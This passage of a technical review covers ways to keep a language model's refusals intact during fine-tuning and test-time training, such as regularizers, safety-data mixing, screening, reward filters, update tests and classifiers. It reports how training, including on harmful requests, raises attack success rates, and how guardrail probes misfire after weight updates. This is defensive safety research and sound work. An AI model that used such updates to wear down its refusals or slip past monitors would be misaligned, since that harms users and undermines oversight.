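Springer and colleagues object that methods of this kind deal only with the initial direction of training, while curvature later bends the path into directions that affect refusals. The objection is strongest when the system chooses the protected directions once and never updates them. In the earlier example of a bending path, where the task loss is −x − xy and the safety loss is 2y², y reaches about 0.47 after ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1. A projection based only on the starting point doesn't change this, because the safety gradient there is zero. If the system recomputes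 the projection at every step, y reaches 0.01 after two steps and stays there.

Adam creates a more practical problem, because its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, in a direction that depends only on the sign of that weight's gradient. If g is (1, 2) and s is (1, −2), projection gives (1.6, 0.8), which no longer conflicts with s. Both numbers are still positive, though, so with a learning rate of 0.1, Adam lowers each weight by 0.1, and the safety loss rises by 0.1 to a first approximation, just as it would without the projection. Projecting Adam's finished step instead of the gradient would solve this.

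### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Alssum's group compared several of these methods. They took the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 that they had taught to refuse and fine-tuned it on harmless data (school maths, film reviews or Python code). Two of the methods closely resemble those above. Dark experience replay (DER) stores safety prompts with the original model's raw token scores and penalises changes to those scores. Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses no safety prompts and penalises changes to the model's last internal state on the task data.

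| Method | Maths ASR | Maths score | Reviews ASR | Reviews score | Code ASR | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Projection | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

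EWC did worst, leaving most of the damage from maths training, and on code it reduced the model's score by more than half. This fits the concern that importance scores for individual weights are too crude, although a different penalty strength might have worked better.

The group recommends DER, largely because it performed better than projection when the training data included harmful answers. On purely harmless data, projection looks at least as good. Its ASR was within a point of DER's on every task, and its task scores were higher on all three. But the difference on maths is only three of 500 questions, and the table gives no spread across repeated runs.

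LwF kept ASR below 5% on every task without needing safety examples during the update. It also caused little over-refusal. In runs that included some harmful answers, LwF models refused 1.4% to 3.0% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 8.9% to 16.1% for DER models. The group didn't report this rate for the model before fine-tuning, so some of DER's over-refusal may have been present in the original model.

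The experiment was probably an easy test for the methods that use safety data, because the 250 to 500 examples they stored came from the same dataset used to train the model to refuse. A company running TTT on someone else's model may not have the developer's safety data, though it could write its own prompts and record the original model's responses.

### Protecting refusal-related directions

A more selective penalty could interfere less with learning. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared a KL penalty with a penalty on drift along one internal direction, using training data that passed on misaligned behaviour. The strongest KL penalty cut the misaligned rate from 29.6% to 3.6% but lowered task accuracy from 99.9% to 87.6%. The penalty on drift cut the rate to 6.5% without lowering accuracy.

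*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) applies a similar idea to refusals. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its internal state. Earlier research found that a few directions in the space of these states strongly influence whether the model refuses. Asif and Amiri locate these directions in the original model and keep them fixed. They freeze the model's weights and train small added modules that edit its internal states. The penalty applies only to the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions.

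For example, suppose a state has two coordinates and refusal depends on the first. An edit of (0.3, 0.4) has a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, because the change of 0.4 in the second coordinate isn't penalized.

The main experiments use harmful training data, but the paper also reports fine-tuning on harmless data. The table shows ASR averaged over three sets of harmful requests:

| Model and training data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, *RefusalGuard* | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, *RefusalGuard* |
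|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, school maths | 42.3% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 36.3% | 4.2% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 35.3% | 4.6% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 37.0% | 5.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The attack success rate fell by more than 30 points in every comparison, while accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. But the penalty isn't the only difference between the two columns, because LoRA changes the weights and *RefusalGuard* edits internal states.

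A separate test on Llama varied only the strength of the penalty. The attack success rate was 41% with no penalty, 12% at a strength of 0.1 and 7% at 0.5, the same as before training. Task accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%. This suggests that the protection comes from the penalty rather than from editing internal states, although it is unclear from the description of the test whether the training data was harmless.

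The precise figures should be read with some caution. Asif and Amiri define exact match as a stricter measure than accuracy, so it shouldn't be higher, but on school maths it is higher in all four results, including 83.5% against 81.0% for Llama with LoRA. They also don't measure over-refusal.

The method computes its penalty on the training text, which is a weakness for TTT too. For a grid puzzle, the penalty discourages edits that move the puzzle's internal states along the refusal directions, but the same modules could still move a harmful request's states along them. The modules can only make edits within a small set of directions, so training may push that whole set away from the refusal directions and protect every request. Or it may suppress movement along the refusal directions only on puzzles, leaving harmful requests unprotected.

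### The first step

Most of these penalties measure how far the model has moved from its original state. The model hasn't moved before the first update, so the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The first step is therefore the same with or without the penalty. This applies to the distance penalty, EWC, LwF, DER and the KL penalty, however large λ is. It also applies to *RefusalGuard* if its edits start at zero.

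The penalty takes effect only from the second step onwards, which hardly matters in long fine-tuning runs but could be decisive in TTT. When Antonelli and colleagues trained models on harmful requests, average ASR@10 was highest after a single step, and none of these penalties would have changed the one-step result. In a two-step run, the penalty affects only the second step. In the distance example above, with λ = 1, it shortens the total movement by 35% over ten steps but only 5% over two.

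The adaptive method of Goel's group can affect the first step in one other way, by multiplying the task loss by as little as 0.1 when the risk score is high. This would make a plain gradient step up to ten times smaller, but Adam's first step would stay almost the same.

Projection does change the first step, as long as the system applies it to Adam's finished update. The system could also take its steps, measure the KL divergence on the safety prompts, and shrink the whole update before using it if the divergence is above a limit. For small updates, KL divergence grows with the square of the update's size, so if the limit is 0.05 and the measured value is 0.20, halving the update should be enough. That would keep about half of the first-order improvement on the task. With LoRA, halving the update means multiplying the matrix it adds to each weight matrix by 0.5.

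A fixed set of safety prompts may still not reveal the damage. If a model trains on a harmful request, it could become much less likely to refuse that request while its responses to the safety prompts hardly change. The operator could also penalise changes in the model's response to the query itself, but for a harmless query, the purpose of the training is to change that response.

### Cost and lost adaptation

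A regularizer adds computation once per model for a fine-tuning service, but on every query for a TTT system. Suppose the safety set has 32 examples of 50 tokens each, or 1,600 tokens. For a 20-token question, each step would process 80 times as much safety text as training text. For a 50,000-token document, the safety set would add only about 3% more text. The extra computation may therefore be acceptable for long documents, where training on the prompt is most useful.

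A smaller safety set might also be enough. In experiments by Alssum's group with some harmful answers in the training data, reducing DER's stored examples from 250 to 50 raised ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

Goel's group report that their method took between 1 and 1.175 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used about twice the memory. Storing the original model's outputs in advance cut memory use to between 1.05 and 1.25 times that of ordinary fine-tuning. This saving depends on training on the same examples many times. A TTT system gets a new text with each query, so it can store outputs in advance only for the fixed safety prompts. If it uses LoRA, it can switch off the added matrices to recover the original model's outputs without keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

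The operator also has to choose λ before seeing the queries. A fine-tuning service can try several values of λ on one dataset and test each resulting model for safety. Repeating that search for every query would take far longer than the update itself, so a single value would have to suit grid puzzles, medical questions and long contracts, even though their gradients may differ greatly in size and direction.

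Too strong a penalty could cancel the benefit of training. *Kevin* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to write fast GPU code, tried a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001. The reward stopped improving, so the researchers limited the size of the gradient instead. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested a coefficient of 0.005 in models that learned from rewards based on their own confidence. The penalty moderately slowed a collapse in the length and variety of responses. This result is encouraging for TTRL, which also relies on self-generated rewards, but it doesn't show that the penalty preserves refusals, because a model can keep writing long and varied responses after it has stopped refusing.

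### The missing experiment

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the nearest published method, which makes regularized updates while handling a query. It changes the numerical representation of the prompt instead of the model's weights, and keeps the changed version pointing in a similar direction to the original. The updates are meant to make the response safer, so the method doesn't show whether a regularizer can protect refusals while a model learns something else. Antonelli's group called for safety training that takes test-time updates into account, but they didn't test a regularization penalty.

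A useful experiment would start with a task that TTT is known to improve, such as grid puzzles with solved examples. Researchers would train the model on the examples for 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps, both without a regularizer and with each of the main types. They would then give each updated model plainly worded harmful requests that were not in the safety set. A second version would train the model on each harmful request before asking the model to respond to it, because Antonelli's group found the damage in that setting.

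The most important control is a lower learning rate with no regularizer. Any method that makes the update smaller will probably preserve some refusals, so the runs being compared must have the same gain in puzzle accuracy. If projection gives an ASR@10 of 5% and a lower learning rate gives 12% for the same gain, projection is worth using. If both give 5%, the operator can lower the learning rate instead.

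The test would also need to count over-refusals and broken responses. Fifty requests would be too few, because at an ASR@10 of 13%, the standard error is about 4.8 percentage points with 50 requests and 2.4 with 200, excluding variation between training runs.

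## Which protections work outside the training loss?

The most promising protection outside the training loss is to use the original model, or a separate classifier, to control whether the updated model may answer. The support for this is mostly reasoning, because researchers appear to have tested only two protections outside the loss under TTT: a filter on rewards and an alarm that compares the model before and after an update. The evidence for the other protections comes from ordinary fine-tuning or from models with frozen weights.

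### Adding safety examples

An operator can add training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. Unlike most penalties, these examples can change even the first gradient step, because they contribute a gradient from the start.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on their seven harmless fine-tuning tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. They took the safety examples from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis, either at random or with a selection method they call DataRx. The table shows ASR averaged over the seven tasks:

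| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, DataRx | Aegis, random | Aegis, DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding none. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. BeaverTails includes unsafe answers, some of which they used to build their "danger" directions, so a random sample may have contained unsafe answers.

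DataRx selects examples with requests that the model currently handles badly. It first averages the model's internal states for 100 refusals and for 100 compliant answers to harmful requests. It then scores any answer by how much closer it is to the refusal average than to the compliance average. For each candidate example, DataRx subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the supplied refusal and keeps the examples with the largest gaps.

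This should help because, in the simplified case where a model can only refuse or comply, the refusal loss has a larger gradient on requests the model is less likely to refuse. If the model refuses with probability p, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of refusing has size 1 − p. The gradient is 0.02 for a request the model refuses 98% of the time and 0.8, forty times as large, for one it refuses 20% of the time.

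The paper's abstract compares DataRx's 13.7% for Llama with the 59.2% from random sampling, but DataRx improves on using no safety data by only 6.5 points. The choice of dataset also mattered a great deal. For Llama and Mistral, random examples from Aegis worked better than carefully selected ones from BeaverTails. Task accuracy mostly stayed within about two points, but when the researchers varied the share of safety data, safer models generally refused more harmless requests.

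For a grid puzzle with 250 training examples, a 1% mix would add two or three refusals. For a single prompt, even one refusal would make up half the training data, far more than in these experiments, and could cause over-refusal. The refusal could also do nothing, because the gradient from a request the model already refuses may be too weak to change the direction of Adam's first step for many weights.

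### Screening the training data

Screening removes risky examples before training. Wang and colleagues calculate the update each example would cause, then measure how far it points along their danger direction rather than their safety direction. Training on the riskiest sets weakened refusals far more than training on the safest ones, so removing the riskiest examples could prevent much of the damage.

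The group also ranked examples with a reward model, a simpler method that scores the safety of the text itself. The average difference in ASR between its riskiest and safest sets was 43.8 points, almost as large as the gradient method's 49.9. The reward model was much worse at ordering the sets in between, but a TTT service may only need to catch the worst examples. The reward model would be less useful for training on a prompt alone, because there is no answer to score.

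Screening a query by its gradient could take about as much compute as one or two extra training steps. TTT already calculates a gradient for each example, but Wang's group got their best rankings from gradients at other sets of weights, where safety was especially sensitive to change, so screening this way would need additional gradients.

Reddy and colleagues greatly reduced the compute needed for gradient screening by using only the last four blocks of the network. They processed the whole Tulu 3 dataset in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, or roughly 0.03 GPU-seconds per example. Removing the riskiest examples this way worked better than filtering with a language-model judge.

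Neither group screened individual queries. A fine-tuning service can rank a whole dataset and remove the worst fifth, but a TTT service sees one query at a time, so it needs a fixed cut-off. If a query's score exceeds it, the service can skip training and answer with the original weights, though the user then loses the benefit of TTT.

### Withholding rewards

In test-time reinforcement learning, the system can withhold rewards from answers of the wrong type. Khattar and colleagues gave no reward to any answer when the majority answer wasn't a number, which amounts to not training on that prompt. This worked when they mixed harmful prompts into maths problems, but failed in two harder cases with deliberately designed prompts.

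The group didn't try the filter on the mixture of maths and harmless instructions that had raised ASR in all five models. The filter would probably have helped, because few answers to open-ended instructions end in a number, and training on maths alone had hardly changed ASR. It adds almost no overhead, but it prevents the model from learning any task without numerical answers.

### Testing the updated model

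After an update, the system can test the new weights and discard them if the model has become less safe. Antonelli and colleagues' alarm is the only version of this check tested with short TTT updates. It tracks 100 harmful requests and 100 maths questions with short answers from the original model. The maths questions help show whether an update has changed the model more generally.

The check runs both sets of examples through the model twice, once with the original weights and once with the updated weights. An operator can store the original model's results, so each query needs only one pass. At 60 tokens per example, that pass processes 12,000 tokens and takes roughly half a second for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100. This adds little time to a procedure that can take minutes.

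The alarm is poor protection against accidental damage, though, because its thresholds let smaller changes through. Lower thresholds would catch more of this damage but also discard more useful updates. Like any fixed set of safety prompts, the test set can also miss damage specific to the request the model has just trained on.

Testing the model's responses would be more direct. *Enmo Safety* (2026) accepts a change only if it increases neither unsafe answers nor refusals of harmless prompts. It applies this rule to filters and instructions outside the model, but the rule could also apply to changes to the model's weights.

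For TTT, the rule would be slow and noisy. With one 150-token response to each of 200 requests, the model would have to generate 30,000 tokens before the user sees an answer. If an update has no real effect and each score is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the rule will reject the update about three-quarters of the time. To avoid this, an operator would have to allow small increases, but the rule would then also accept updates that cause real damage of that size.

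### Asking the original model first

A system can give each query to the original model before training. If the original model refuses, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the system trains the model, and the updated model answers.

Having the original model screen requests before the updated model sees them would block most of the harm that Antonelli's group measured, where models complied with requests they had almost always refused before the update. If the original model fails to refuse a harmful request 2% of the time, at most 2% of attempts can reach the updated model. The system should store the original model's first decision on each request and reuse it, because otherwise a user could get more chances by pressing "regenerate".

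The check also takes little compute. Refusals usually show in the first few words, so the original model only needs to read the prompt and write a short opening. Reddy's group notes that the backward pass of training normally takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so reading the prompt once should take about a third of the compute of a gradient step on the same text.

The main disadvantage is that the system keeps the original model's mistakes. Users would still get its needless refusals, even if TTT would have removed them. The check also misses harm that the update introduces, such as a dangerous answer to a question the original would have answered safely.

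### Using a separate classifier

A classifier that reads the updated model's answer can catch some of those cases. TTT doesn't change a separate classifier's weights, and checking a short answer takes only one pass over the text. The classifier will still make mistakes. The Llama3 70B judge that Antonelli's group used wrongly approved 6 of the 300 labelled responses and flagged some safe ones. The judge's failure to recognise broken text matters less here than in measuring safety, because the user loses little when the classifier blocks gibberish.

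Probes are classifiers that need less compute and read the model's internal states instead of its text, which makes them vulnerable to changes in the weights. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

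The probes still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as before. The problem was that all the scores had shifted while the threshold stayed the same. For example, if the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15%, even though the ranking of prompts hasn't changed.

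Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed the false-positive rate in all nine comparisons in the first part of the study. Those comparisons used published model updates, which probably involved much more training than a few TTT steps, so the drift under TTT may be smaller. Adding safety examples could increase the drift, however, because Shire and Kim found in a separate experiment that safety-oriented fine-tuning moved the false-positive rate more than the same amount of general fine-tuning.

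A test-time training system can avoid the problem by applying the probe to the original model's internal states. It can check the prompt before training. Once the answer is finished, it can switch off the update and run the answer through the original model to check that too.

### Adjusting the prompt instead of the weights

The method in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* changes the prompt's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model) but not the model's weights. The paper doesn't combine the method with test-time training.

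The system generates a response and scores it with OpenAI's moderation service, which covers 13 categories of harm. If the highest score is 0.1 or more, the system adds small random changes to the embeddings, checks how each change affects the score, and moves the embeddings in the direction that seems to lower it. It repeats this up to ten times.

On 400 plainly worded harmful requests, flagged responses fell from 17 to 0 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 42 to 14 for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma. The other three models ended with none. Prompts that needed adjustment took about 10 to 20 seconds on average, depending on the model.

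The moderation service supplied both the target and the final score, so harmful responses that the service misses wouldn't show up in the results. The paper reports that scores didn't rise on 210 harmless prompts, but a needless refusal would usually get a low score too, so this doesn't show whether the system refuses harmless requests. Over-refusal is probably limited, since the system makes no change when its first response to a prompt scores below 0.1.

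In principle, a system could use this method after a TTT update. But the paper suggests it works less well for models with weak safety training, which could explain the Gemma result. If TTT has weakened a model's refusals, a safe response may be harder to find. A provider with a moderation service could instead withhold the flagged answer, which would be faster.

### Resetting or keeping the updates

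The best combination depends on whether the provider resets the model after each query:

| Protection | Extra work per query | Provider that resets | Provider that keeps updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | A few training examples | May help with solved examples | May slow the drift, but over-refusal could build up |
| Screening | Up to about two training steps | Skips training on risky queries | More valuable, because a bad update affects later users |
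| Reward filter | Almost none | Suits numerical tasks | Suits numerical tasks |
| Testing the update | About 12,000 tokens | Poor value for unrelated requests | Important, and can run at intervals |
| Original model first | One pass and a short reply | Probably the best first check | Works if the original stays available |
| Text classifier | One pass over the answer | Catches some new harm | Catches some new harm |
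| Adjusting the prompt | 10–20 seconds if flagged | Untested with TTT | Untested with TTT |

A provider that resets the model after each query has little reason to run a broad safety test on every update, because the updated model will answer only one query. The provider can check that query directly by giving it to the original model first and then running a text classifier on the final answer.

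A provider that keeps its updates needs those checks and regular tests of the model as a whole. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends building a test set from past failures, releasing updates in stages and undoing them automatically when set conditions are met. It acknowledges that stricter checks delay useful improvements. Testing at intervals limits the extra computation. For example, generating ten responses to each of 200 requests after every 1,000 updates averages two extra responses per update.

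*STABLE* (2025) tests a related idea on a series of LoRA updates to Qwen2.5 7B. If an update exceeds a set limit, the system shrinks or rejects it. This reduced forgetting while still letting the model learn, but the method was meant to preserve knowledge rather than refusals.

A budget for each update doesn't limit the total drift, and neither does a penalty measured from the previous version. Suppose ten equal updates each produce a KL divergence of 0.05 from the previous version, and all move the weights in the same direction. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the total divergence from the original could be around 100 times that of a single update. The provider should compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version.

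If a regular test fails, the provider can return to the last version that passed. If it has saved each LoRA update, it can look for the cause by testing the version halfway through the series, then repeating this on whichever half contains the change. About ten tests would find a single harmful update among 1,000. If many updates each did a little damage, there would be no single cause, and the provider would have to discard the whole series.
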